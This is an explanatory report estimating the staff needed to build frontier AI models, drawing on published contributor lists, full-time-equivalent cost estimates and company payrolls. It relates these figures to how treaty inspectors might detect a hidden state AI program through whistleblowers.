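# Headcount Required to Build a Frontier AI Model

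## What building a frontier model involves and how its staff can be counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all train such models, using researchers, software engineers, data specialists and people who keep computing clusters running. The number of people required affects hiring and cost. It also affects whether a state or company could build a frontier model in secret, because anyone who works on the project might reveal it.

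Published headcounts range from one person to several thousand. The American startup Mirendil attributes its October 2026 coding model to a single researcher directing AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work, such as writing code and running experiments, with little supervision. The industry usually expects a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to take at least several dozen people, and large firms often assign hundreds, according to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

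Much of this gap arises because the two figures cover different groups. Mirendil's figure of one researcher covers the human staff of a single project, but not the agents or the many programmers who wrote the general software libraries the project uses. Anthropic's figure of 5,300 includes all the company's employees, whether or not they work on training models.

### The work, from data to evaluation

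Leading developers keep the structure of their training teams secret. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, is one of the more detailed public descriptions. Its account of the frontier laboratories is secondhand, based on off-the-record conversations with their leaders. Its numbers for Tülu 3, an openly documented project that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2024, come from the author's own work on the project.

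The work begins with data. Engineers write programs that collect web pages, computer code and documents, then remove duplicates and junk. Researchers decide on the mixture, such as how much code to include relative to ordinary prose. Interconnects ranks data among the work that most often improves a model. On Tülu 3, curating data probably took most of the team's hours. The scarcest resource after computing power was people willing to run one tedious data experiment after another.

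Alongside the data work, researchers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. Trying every idea at full size would cost too much, so they train small models and extrapolate using scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's performance to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Tülu 3 covered only the later stages of training, but its experiments also mostly used smaller models. About 80% used a model of 8 billion parameters, about 19% used one of 70 billion, and only a handful used the largest, at 405 billion. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved models in all, including some intermediate versions and some competitors' models.

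Each experiment involves proposing an idea, writing the code and judging the result. Different people can do these tasks, and AI agents can do some of them. At Mirendil, agents ran the experiments, while researchers picked the ideas worth trying and decided whether to believe the results, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

The full-size run needs a computing cluster, in which thousands of specialized chips work on one calculation. Infrastructure staff build, supply, run and guard the data centers and clusters. Systems engineers write the software that divides the calculation among the chips and restarts it when hardware fails. Interconnects advises against separating these engineers from the researchers, because the engineers are building tools for the next model and need to know what it will look like.

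Pretraining comes next. In this long, expensive first stage of training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, code or images. A developer makes only a few big runs a year, and an improvement that isn't ready when a run starts has to wait for the next one. The run itself occupies few people. Engineers watch for faults, researchers watch the error rate, and a senior employee occasionally has to decide whether to stop and go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

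A pretrained model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers the stages that turn it into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. Researchers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. For its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) ran reinforcement learning over thousands of steps and trained separate models for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. This kind of work divides easily among groups with different expertise. Large developers often have separate teams for reasoning, for the model's character, or for the versions they sell to programmers.

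Staff evaluate the model at all of these stages. They build tests, run them on each promising version and look for weaknesses that don't show up in the scores. Tülu 3 had about ten target evaluations, while frontier laboratories have hundreds. Some of the testing needs human judges. Microsoft AI, for example, supplemented public benchmarks by having people compare two models' answers side by side.

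A developer can easily add people to acquire data, write evaluations or connect the model to products, but Interconnects judges that scaling up the small group who make the final decisions on architecture and data "seems impossible." The core modeling teams at successful companies stay small while the companies grow, and too many people "doing stuff" around them can make the model worse. A developer's large staff is therefore weak evidence that the model needed a large staff. Some of those people may have made it a little better or got it out a little sooner, and some may have got in the way.

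### Four ways of counting

The simplest method is to count the people credited. Many developers publish a technical report with a list of contributors, often sorted by role. The developer decides whom to credit, so the list may include both someone who helped for a week and someone who worked on the project for a year, and it may omit contractors.

Full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure working time instead of the number of people. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. Calculating the total work also requires a duration. For example, six FTEs for a year do the same amount of work as twelve for six months.

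Company payroll counts everyone a developer employs on a given date. It is usually the easiest number to find and the one least closely tied to the work of building a model. Interconnects notes that most employees at the leading AI companies do not work on modeling research.

The last count is the smallest team that could build a frontier model. This number is a matter of judgment, because such a team may never have existed. It depends on what the team is assumed to have at the start, such as published methods, rented chips or capable AI agents.

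In a hypothetical project, nine employees and one outside contractor spend a year building a model at a company with 40 employees. The headcount could be 9, 10 or 40, depending on whether it covers only the employees who built the model, everyone who built it, or all of the company's employees.

| Who | Time on the project | FTEs | Names credited | On payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 researchers | Full time, all year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
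| 4 data and evaluation engineers | Half time, all year | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 post-training specialists | Full time, three months | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 outside cluster contractor | Half time, all year | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 authors of older code and the chief executive | None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 28 other employees | None | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **12** | **40** |

The same model took 6, 12 or 40 people, depending on which column of the table is used. No column gives the smallest team that could build it. If the project's leader believes that the three researchers and the contractor could rebuild the model in a year from their notes, that number is four, though a more cautious leader might say six.

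Ten people did the work, but none of these numbers is ten. This matters for secrecy because an engineer who works half time can reveal as much about the project as one who works full time. An FTE estimate will tend to understate the number of people who could reveal the project, while a payroll figure will usually overstate it.

### First builds and rebuilds

In a first build, the team has to work out new methods to make a model more capable than any before it. A rebuild reaches a level of capability that already exists, using methods that the team already knows or that others have published. People on a first build spend much of their time on ideas that fail. A rebuilding team can skip most of those failures, so it needs fewer researchers per engineer.

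Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes roughly "10x the resources" of repeating work that others have documented extensively. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, but once its approach was published, two to four focused engineers could apply it.

I would not apply this apparent fall of five to ten times or more to a whole frontier model. The figure of more than 20 counts credited names, while two to four is a guess at the smallest team, so some of the drop comes from comparing different measures. "Resources" also covers computing power and money as well as staff. And Tülu 3 began from Llama 3.1 models that Meta had already pretrained, so neither the 20 nor the four includes anyone who did pretraining. The example supports the direction of the difference and suggests that it is probably large.

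### Why a verifier cares about headcount

Headcount also matters if states agree to limit AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. It would also restrict research toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Each party would want assurance that the others had no hidden program, meaning AI development concealed from other states or from the agreement's inspectors.

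Much of the verification would rely on chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and they are expensive and specialized. But inspectors may not find every chip, and research on better algorithms can proceed without a large cluster. To verify the research restrictions, the draft relies on information from people, through interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources.

The number of such people depends partly on the kind of build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed limit. A team that secretly repeated that training would break the agreement but need only the smaller staff of a rebuild. A team trying to go beyond what anyone had published before the halt would need the larger staff of a first build.

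Anyone who knows of a hidden program could become a whistleblower, defector or intelligence source. A whistleblower reveals the violation on purpose, a defector takes the knowledge to another country, and an intelligence source stays in place and passes it to a foreign service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) contrasts whistleblowers with employees who may reveal a violation by accident when inspectors interview them. It also proposes letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence, so that they can recognize a false one.

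Several proposals aim to make such disclosures more likely. The measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) include asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The paper rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year, but this rating covers only how readily states could set them up, not how many violations they would catch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility.

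Those authors also suggest using financial intelligence to detect hiring, and sting operations that try to recruit researchers to a fake secret project. Both would make a large staff riskier even if no one on it leaked anything. A program that needs 200 specialists will probably have to approach more than 200, and those who decline may still remember the offer.

However, not everyone on the staff knows enough to expose the program. Witting staff are the people in a hidden program who know its purpose or know that it is concealed. Managers can limit their number through compartmentation, which means dividing the work so that each person learns only what their task requires. If the invented ten-person project were secret, the contractor might believe that the cluster was for weather forecasting. The three researchers would count as witting because they would know what they were training, even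 if they thought inspectors had approved it. In that case, they could be especially dangerous to the program in an interview, since they would see no reason to lie.

Compartmentation also hinders the work itself. Interconnects advises training teams to avoid information silos, because people need to build quickly on one another's results and leaders need to hear what is working from those closest to the model. A hidden program that withheld information from its engineers would lose some of this exchange, and might need more time or more people to reach the same model.

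## Contributor lists in published model reports

Contributor lists are the most detailed public record of who builds frontier models. OpenAI named 31 people for GPT-3 in 2020. In 2025, Google reported that more than 3,000 people worked on Gemini 2.5. Some of that increase reflects the more difficult work of building bigger models, but much of it comes from work on apps and testing, and from looser standards for who gets credit.

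### The lists since 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists 31 contributors to GPT-3 and describes what each one did. Seven wrote the model and the training software, four ran the pretraining experiments, and two prepared the training data. Some people did more than one of these jobs. Another six tuned OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently.

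Counts differ even for this short list. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives 25 contributors for GPT-3 rather than 31. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. The paper estimates the cost of research and development staff, excluding operations and data center employees. It doesn't explain the figure, but it probably leaves out the six cluster engineers.

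The lists grew quickly after that. OpenAI credited 279 different people in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Epoch counted 284, possibly because at least four people appear under more than one spelling of their name. Epoch counted 941 names for Google's first Gemini models, released nine months after GPT-4. Of these, 428 were listed simply as "Contributors", a role that *Gemini* (2023) defines as being "partially involved with the effort."

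The "Contributors" list in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) passes 100 names before the end of the letter G. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 core contributors whose first names begin with A, B, C or D. DeepSeek published a contributor list in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) in December 2024 and another in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) a year later.

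Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists over 3,000 contributors, including operations staff as well as researchers and engineers, in random order and without roles. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists only 64 core contributors to a model that handles images as well as text. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower project than Gemini and has a shorter list.

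In the table below, "at least" marks a minimum, which counts only the stretch of the alphabet given in the last column.

| Model | Date of report | Names | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | Everyone with a described task |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 279 | All OpenAI credits, each person once |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 941 | All roles, as counted by Cottier and colleagues; 428 were partially involved |
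| Llama 3 | July 2024 | At least 102 | "Contributors" only, first names from A to Grant |
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | At least 57 | Core contributors only, first names from A to D |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | At least 97 | Research and engineering, first names from A to Y.K. |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | Over 3,000 | Google's own figure, with operations staff |
| Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | 64 | Core contributors only |
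| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | At least 94 | Research and engineering, first names from A to R |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 | At least 88 | Contributors, surnames from A to Hauth |

The rows don't form a trend line because the contributor counts cover different groups. The count for Gemini 2.5 is almost fifty times the count for Qwen3-VL, but it includes operations staff across a very large company, while the Qwen3-VL count covers only core contributors. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many more people Google needed than Alibaba.

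### GPT-4, job by job

GPT-4's contributor list is old but still unusually informative, because OpenAI sorted the names under dozens of specific tasks. The next table shows the number of people under each main heading and how many of them do not appear in any row above.

| Heading | People | Not in a row above |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 68 | 68 |
| Long context (handling long documents) | 8 | 1 |
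| Vision | 38 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 71 | 50 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 128 | 68 |
| Deployment | 68 | 40 |
| Additional contributions | 84 | 34 |
| **Total** | **465** | **279** |

Adding up the names under each heading gives 465, which overstates the number of people by two thirds. Anyone who estimates a team's size by summing its sub-teams will make this mistake, counting the most versatile staff the most times. One engineer might have helped with the training software, monitored the run, and then worked on the version that accepts images.

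The first four rows cover the work of making the model itself and list 137 people. The other 142 people, about half the list, are credited only with testing GPT-4, putting it into products or supporting the company around it.

Of the 38 people credited with work on GPT-4's vision, 20 also worked on pretraining and three others on reinforcement learning. If everyone else had done the same work, a text-only GPT-4 would have had 122 builders, only 15 fewer than the actual model.

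The largest pretraining group is data, with 36 names. Twenty-five people worked on infrastructure, which here means scaling up the cluster, writing the software that spreads training across it, and finding hardware that produced wrong results. Fifteen worked on the architecture and on optimization, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. These groups also overlap. Of the 68 people, 27 have no pretraining credit except for data, which leaves 41 who designed the model, ran the machines or monitored the training run.

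OpenAI's contributor list credits 24 people with "training run babysitting", or monitoring the run. This stage needs little attention at any one moment, but a run goes on day and night, and a fault might lie in the chips, the network, the data or the mathematics. Most of the 24 specialized in one of these areas and had other pretraining jobs as well. The list doesn't include hours, so it doesn't show how many people were on duty at once.

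The 71 people listed under reinforcement learning and alignment did most of the post-training. They built datasets, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and improved its coding. Only 12 are credited with the main post-training runs, while many more prepared and checked what went into them.

Evaluation has the longest list, with 128 people, 68 of them new. Many were employees, including security and policy staff, who tried to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release. A developer that kept its model secret could skip some of this work, such as studying the model's likely economic effects, but would still have to find out whether the model worked.

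Legal and business staff add little to the headcount. OpenAI credited four people with legal work, but two of them also appear under pretraining data and a third under privacy evaluations, so legal work adds only one person. Six people worked on contracts, pricing and finance. Another 14 worked on communications, but a hidden program would hardly need them.

### More work or more credit?

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 lists come from the same company less than three years apart, so comparing them can show how crediting changed. The number of people credited for pretraining data rose from two to 36. GPT-4 was a bigger project, so some of that increase must reflect more people working on the data.

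Contributor lists have grown partly because crediting practices changed. Brown and colleagues thanked four people in the GPT-3 paper's acknowledgments for helping run evaluations on OpenAI's infrastructure, but did not list them as contributors. They thanked 16 people by name in total, along with OpenAI's entire infrastructure and supercomputing teams. The main credits for GPT-4 include people who helped run evaluations.

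OpenAI also credited some GPT-4 contributors for work done before the project. Fourteen people appear under a heading for foundational research on training models from human feedback, including InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. One of them appears nowhere else on the list. That research probably helped GPT-4, but someone repeating the project could read the published papers instead of hiring the researchers.

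The ninefold growth from 31 contributors for GPT-3 to 279 for GPT-4 is a poor guide to how much more labor GPT-4 took. Excluding the 142 people not credited with any training work leaves 137, but that number still isn't cleanly comparable to GPT-3's 31, because GPT-3's list includes people who studied misuse and bias. Labor probably rose substantially, but these lists don't show by what factor.

### DeepSeek's lists and the people who stayed

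DeepSeek sorts its people much more coarsely, using three headings in the V3.2 report: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. The first heading covers both the people who designed the architecture and those who kept the cluster running, so outsiders can't tell how many worked on pretraining, infrastructure or post-training.

The business and compliance list has at least 14 names, compared with the four lawyers listed for GPT-4, which suggests fairly generous crediting. The boundaries between headings are also loose, since two people listed under research and engineering in the V3 report appear under business and compliance a year later.

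DeepSeek's lists are better for following people over time, because it marks those who have left the team with an asterisk, a practice that continues in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The two earlier lists can be compared directly for first names from A to R, under research and engineering:

| | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 63 | 94 |
| Marked as having left | 7 | 6 |
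| Still on the team | 56 | 88 |

The V3.2 report lists all 56 people who were still on the team at the time of the V3 report, one of them now under business and compliance. Three of the 56 have an asterisk marking them as departed, so 53, or 95%, stayed for the year. The seven who had already left by December 2024 are not on the later list, so DeepSeek doesn't simply carry old names forward.

The team also grew in this part of the alphabet, from 56 to 88. If the rest of the list grew as fast, V3.2 would have about 145 research and engineering names up to Y.K., compared with V3's 97. DeepSeek's reputation as a very small team was therefore less accurate at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, although some of the new names may belong to interns or people who helped only briefly. Three of the new names already have asterisks.

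OpenAI kept fewer of its contributors between GPT-3 and GPT-4, over a much longer period. Of GPT-3's 31 contributors, 18 are among the OpenAI staff credited for GPT-4 almost three years later. Those 18 include only one of the four people who ran GPT-3's pretraining experiments. Dario Amodei, who had designed and led the GPT-3 research, was running Anthropic by then.

OpenAI built GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3, after losing many of the people who led GPT-3. All six of GPT-3's cluster engineers have pretraining credits for GPT-4. This suggests that a developer can lose many of a project's leaders and still build a better model, provided that enough of the others stay.

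Absence from a list is weaker evidence that someone left than an asterisk is. Prafulla Dhariwal, who worked on GPT-3's training software, is missing from the GPT-4 credits but appears in the GPT-4o list as overall multimodal lead. He may have worked on other OpenAI projects in between. Counting him as someone who left would be wrong, and the 13 missing names may include others like him.

People who leave are a particular problem for a hidden program, since they take what they know to places where managers can no longer watch them. Even DeepSeek, which kept nearly everyone for a year, had lost ten of the 63 people in the first column by the end of 2025. All of them had worked openly. A secret employer might make it harder to leave, but it might also give its staff more reason to leave.

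### People the lists leave out

The largest omissions are people outside the developer's own research staff. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for designing and managing the infrastructure on which it trained GPT-4, but did not name anyone who worked there. Apple trained the server model in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) on 8,192 of Google's cloud chips. The people who maintained those chips presumably worked for Google, so a list of Apple's contributors would not normally include them.

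Alibaba left out people much closer to the project. Bai and colleagues list 64 core contributors to Qwen3-VL, then thank seven teams, naming only their leaders. If each team had ten people, the total would be 134. The teams' actual sizes and the time they spent on the project aren't public, so 64 is best read as the size of the core group.

Contributor lists also often omit data workers. GPT-4's list includes a lead for human data, two product managers and an operations manager, but has no heading for the people who wrote or rated the examples. DeepSeek names annotators, so its list could look longer than OpenAI's for work that both companies needed. The contractors who do this work may far outnumber the staff who manage them.

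Outside testers belong in some headcounts but not others. OpenAI named 41 experts who had tested early versions of GPT-4, listing them in the acknowledgments instead of the main credits. They didn't build the model, so a count of the staff required can leave them out. But a count of the people who could have revealed the model before its release has to include them, because they had all used it.

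Contributor lists also leave out the labor behind published research. *DeepSeek-V4* cites Muon, a training method that seven people devised, and a paper by 28 others on using it for large language models. If DeepSeek relied on the method, which a citation doesn't prove, it benefited from the work of those 35 people without adding them to its team or having to keep them quiet. This is partly why a team rebuilding a model can be small.

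Finally, a company may leave people out on purpose, to stop rivals from hiring them or to hide what they work on. Such omissions are hard to detect, because the list looks the same whether someone was left out or never worked on the project. DeepSeek prints only initials in place of a few people's given names, such as H. Zhang and Y.K. Li, though this may simply be what those employees wanted. Omissions would matter most in a secret project, which might publish a model and credit only the staff it was willing to acknowledge.

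How much these gaps matter depends on what the builder already has. Azure's engineers and the data workers count toward the labor needed to build a model from nothing. A state that already had a working cluster and a large stock of training data could do without many of them. Researchers whose methods are already published count toward neither project, unless those methods are no longer enough.

### Why Google's lists are so much longer than DeepSeek's

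Google probably credited more than ten times as many people for Gemini 2.5 as DeepSeek did for V3.2. Google may have needed more people to reach the same capability, been building more things, or given credit more freely.

Scope is a strong explanation for the difference between the two contributor lists. Gemini handled text, images, audio and video from the start, while DeepSeek-V3 was a text model. Google's list also covers the Gemini app. A later revision of *Gemini* lists 44 leads for the app and 34 for the model. The app's leads include people responsible for serving it to users, checking its factual accuracy and supporting more languages. Of the 34 model leads, five ran operations, one led product and four led work on vision or audio.

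The project also drew staff from Google's DeepMind, Research, Cloud and Assistant teams, and from several other units. DeepSeek had no comparable range of older products to connect to its model.

A generous definition of "contributor" also explains a good deal of the gap between the Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 counts, but not all of it. Of the people Epoch counted for the first Gemini models, 428 (45%) were only partially involved. Cottier and colleagues assumed that each of them typically gave about 1% of a full-time job, and thought that even this might be too high. Without them, 513 names remain, still far more than the roughly 97 for DeepSeek-V3's research and engineering.

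DeepSeek doesn't seem especially strict about whom it credits, since it lists annotators, compliance staff and people who have already left. Its short list is therefore probably not just the result of leaving people out. It may have a higher threshold for crediting brief or occasional help, since it has no category like Google's for people who were partially involved.

Gemma 4 is a partial test, because it comes from the same company but covers less. Its list has 88 names with surnames up to Hauth. A little under a third of the surnames in GPT-4's list come that early in the alphabet, and if the same is true of Gemma, its full list has roughly 300 names. That would be about a tenth of the figure for Gemini 2.5, so Google evidently doesn't credit 3,000 people on every model.

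However, Gemma's lower count doesn't mean that 300 people could have built it on their own. At least 20 of the 88 are also on the Gemini 2.5 list, and they could bring methods, data and software from one project to the other. Gemma's list may leave out colleagues who created those things for Gemini. Reliance on published research causes the same problem, but an outside team couldn't necessarily copy work done inside the company.

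The hardest explanation to test is that building Gemini required more people than building GPT-4. The first Gemini models came out in the same year as GPT-4, and Google reported that its largest model set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks. That improvement might have required some extra staff, but it seems unlikely to have required three times as many people, given how many of the people Google listed worked on the app or helped part-time.

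A better comparison is between people who did similar jobs. OpenAI credited 122 people with building the text side of GPT-4. DeepSeek credited at least 97 with research and engineering on V3, and adding the remaining names under Y and Z would bring the total closer to 122 or past it. These two counts look much closer than the total numbers of names listed by Google and DeepSeek.

The comparison is still imperfect. GPT-4 was the first model of its kind when OpenAI released it in March 2023, while DeepSeek trained V3 more than a year later, when much more was known about how to make such a model. But DeepSeek also had to do new engineering to train V3 efficiently. DeepSeek's heading may also include people whom OpenAI would have listed under evaluation or deployment.

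Scope therefore seems to be the main reason Google's lists are longer, followed by crediting habits. Any difference in the number of people needed is too small, or too mixed up with those two factors, to measure from names. The lists with usable roles suggest that roughly 100 to 150 people worked directly on building a single general-purpose text model. The full-time equivalent would be lower, since many of them also had other work. None of these companies was trying to find the smallest team that could do the job.

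## Full-time-equivalent estimates and company payrolls

Contributor lists don't usually show hours, so outsiders have to estimate them. Cottier and colleagues made one of the few detailed attempts in their study of training costs. They covered GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3) and Gemini Ultra (the largest of Google's first Gemini models).

### From names to working time

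The estimate multiplies four numbers:

staff cost = contributors × share of full time × yearly pay × years of development

The number of contributors comes from the models' technical reports. The years counted run from the first experiments to publication, so they include failed attempts as well as the final training run. Pay includes salary, the employer's taxes and benefits, and equity (shares in the company). Cottier and colleagues used data from two websites that collect pay figures and arrived at a median of $330,000 a year. Their 90% interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value, was $210,000 to $690,000. Most of that width comes from equity, which had an interval of $35,000 to $490,000, compared with $140,000 to $160,000 for base salaries.

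The share of a full-time job that each contributor worked is harder to estimate. For every model except Gemini Ultra, the full-time-equivalent estimates assume a share between 5% and 80%, with a median of 20%. That median is four times the low end of the range and a quarter of the high end.

Applied to the 284 names that Epoch counted for GPT-4, a 20% share gives about 57 FTEs. The ends of the interval give very different teams:

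| Assumed share of full time | FTEs from 284 names | Yearly cost at $330,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | $5 million |
| 20% | 57 | $19 million |
| 80% | 227 | $75 million |

These figures cover researchers, engineers and managers. Cottier and colleagues left out operations and data center employees, as well as the cost of acquiring training data.

### What staff added to the cost

Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, depending on the model. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64%, and energy for only 2% to 6%. Excluding equity, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%. This lower range is probably a better guide to a government program, which would have no equity to offer.

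OPT-175B falls within these ranges too. Meta's team followed a published design, but research staff were still a substantial part of the cost, at least if they spent as much of their time on the project as Cottier and colleagues assumed.

The cost shares also give a rough estimate of the total work behind GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of its whole development at $90 million. If staff made up at least 29% of the total cost and hardware at most 64%, staff cost at least about $40 million. A team of 57 FTEs at $19 million a year would cost that much after a little over two years, which comes to at least 120 person-years (one person-year is one FTE working for one year).

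The $90 million covers only the value that the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it for GPT-4. Buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million. If a state had to buy a cluster for a single secret model and couldn't use it for anything else afterward, staff would be a much smaller share of its costs.

### Why 20% is an assumption

Cottier and colleagues estimated the 20% rather than measuring it. They chose a wide range after looking at the number and type of contributors, and the ends of that range determine the median. They describe the inputs to their staff estimate as "all quite uncertain."

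The range of 29% to 49% shows how the central estimates differ among the four models, but leaves out most of the uncertainty about each one. Suppose a model's staff came to a third of its cost, assuming each contributor worked 20% of full time. Staff would be only 11% of the cost if contributors actually worked 5% of full time, and 67% if they worked 80%.

This method also supports a reasonable central estimate for GPT-4 that is higher than 57. A team's total labor depends on the average share of time its members give, which can exceed the median. If four people give 10% of their time to a project and a fifth gives 60%, the median is 10% but the average is 20%. The distribution that Cottier and colleagues used has an average of about 28%, because a few people working nearly full time raise it. If GPT-4's contributors varied in this way, independently of one another, they would have supplied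 about 80 FTEs. The totals of 14 and 227 would require the whole team to average 5% or 80%, which seems unlikely for a list that mixes training engineers with lawyers.

OpenAI's headings allow another rough check. If the 137 people credited with making GPT-4 gave half their time and the other 142 gave 5%, the total would be about 76 FTEs. If the 137 worked full time instead, it would be about 144. These shares are invented, as the 20% was, but they at least distinguish the people who trained the model from those who publicized it.

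The same 20% is probably too low for GPT-3. Epoch counted 25 contributors, which would make only five FTEs, and that is hard to believe when seven people wrote the model and the training software. A short list tends to contain the people who did most of the work, so the average share should fall as more people are credited. Applying the same share to GPT-3 and GPT-4 makes estimated labor grow elevenfold, as fast as the number of names, but the real increase was probably smaller.

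### The Gemini estimate

For Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues did vary the share by role, because Google had sorted its contributors that way. This makes a large difference to the estimate. A uniform 20% would convert the 941 contributors to 188 FTEs, whereas at about 1% each, the 428 partially involved people add only about four.

Even so, the paper cautions that Gemini Ultra's staff share of 49%, the highest of the four models, is probably unusually high for a frontier model. One reason is that Google trained it on chips of its own design, which cost Google less than buying another company's, so staff make up a larger share of the total cost. The other is that the estimate starts from the number of contributors, and Google listed more than three times as many as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

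Removing the 428 people altogether would barely change the estimate, so any serious error must come from the other 513, whose hours are also unknown. If each of them worked 20% of full time, they would supply about 103 FTEs, and at 40% they would supply about 205.

### Pay has changed since the estimate

The $330,000 figure is also out of date for the leading American companies. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's monthly cost per employee above $100,000, or more than $1.2 million a year. Anthropic's accounts support this. EconoTimes reported that the company's personnel expenses for the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, or about $525 million a month. Divided among the roughly 5,300 people employed at the end of September, that is about $99,000 each per month. The actual figure was probably higher, because the company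 presumably had fewer employees earlier in the year.

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Most of this was salaries and share awards.

Such figures make estimating headcount from spending risky. $100 million pays for about 300 person-years at $330,000 each, but only 83 at $1.2 million. An analyst who learned a secret program's budget but assumed the wrong pay could misjudge the size of its staff by a factor of three or four.

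Much of the recent pay is stock. Anthropic linked a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based compensation to its growing headcount, while cash compensation rose by $510 million. The recorded cost of stock depends on what investors think the company is worth, so it can rise without anyone doing more work. A state that could persuade or compel researchers to join could get the same number of hours for far less pay.

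Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so personnel made up 26% of its combined spending on personnel, computing and infrastructure. That is just below the older staff shares of 29% to 49%, but the closeness may be a coincidence. The personnel figure includes sales staff, and the computing figure presumably includes the cost of running Claude for customers as well as training it.

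### Company payrolls

Using payroll figures avoids the need to estimate how many hours each person worked. The 2023 figures below come from The Information, a technology publication, and the later figures for Anthropic come from the company's registration filing.

| Company | Date | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 |
| OpenAI | Later in 2023 | 770 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | About 4,500 |
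| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 |

OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it published GPT-4. The 284 names on the model's contributor list equal about three quarters of that payroll, but only 137 of them have a credit for making the model, which equals 37%. The 57 FTEs equal 15%. Some of the people on the list may have left by February, and OpenAI was probably smaller when it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

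Payroll is most useful as an upper limit on the FTEs behind a model when the company is young and does little else. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its own staff can't have supplied many more than 85 FTEs. The actual number was probably well below that. The first Claude was less capable than GPT-4. Several of Anthropic's founders had already worked on GPT-3, so a team without their experience might have needed more people.

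The limit becomes much looser as a company grows. Anthropic was already a large business when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.286 billion, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. It needed people to sell Claude, negotiate contracts and help customers. The number of these employees depends on the size of the business, and Anthropic would have needed them even if it had bought the model from someone else.

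A company's technical staff are a closer match, though still a poor one. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the total, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. At 56%, about 3,000 of the 5,300 employees would be technical. But the study's "technical" category is much wider than research and includes people who build products.

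The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) that Anthropic had tripled in size over the previous year. The number of technical jobs was still rising even as their share fell. Anthropic attributed the falling share partly to the ordinary growth of business departments and partly to coding tools that let other employees write their own software.

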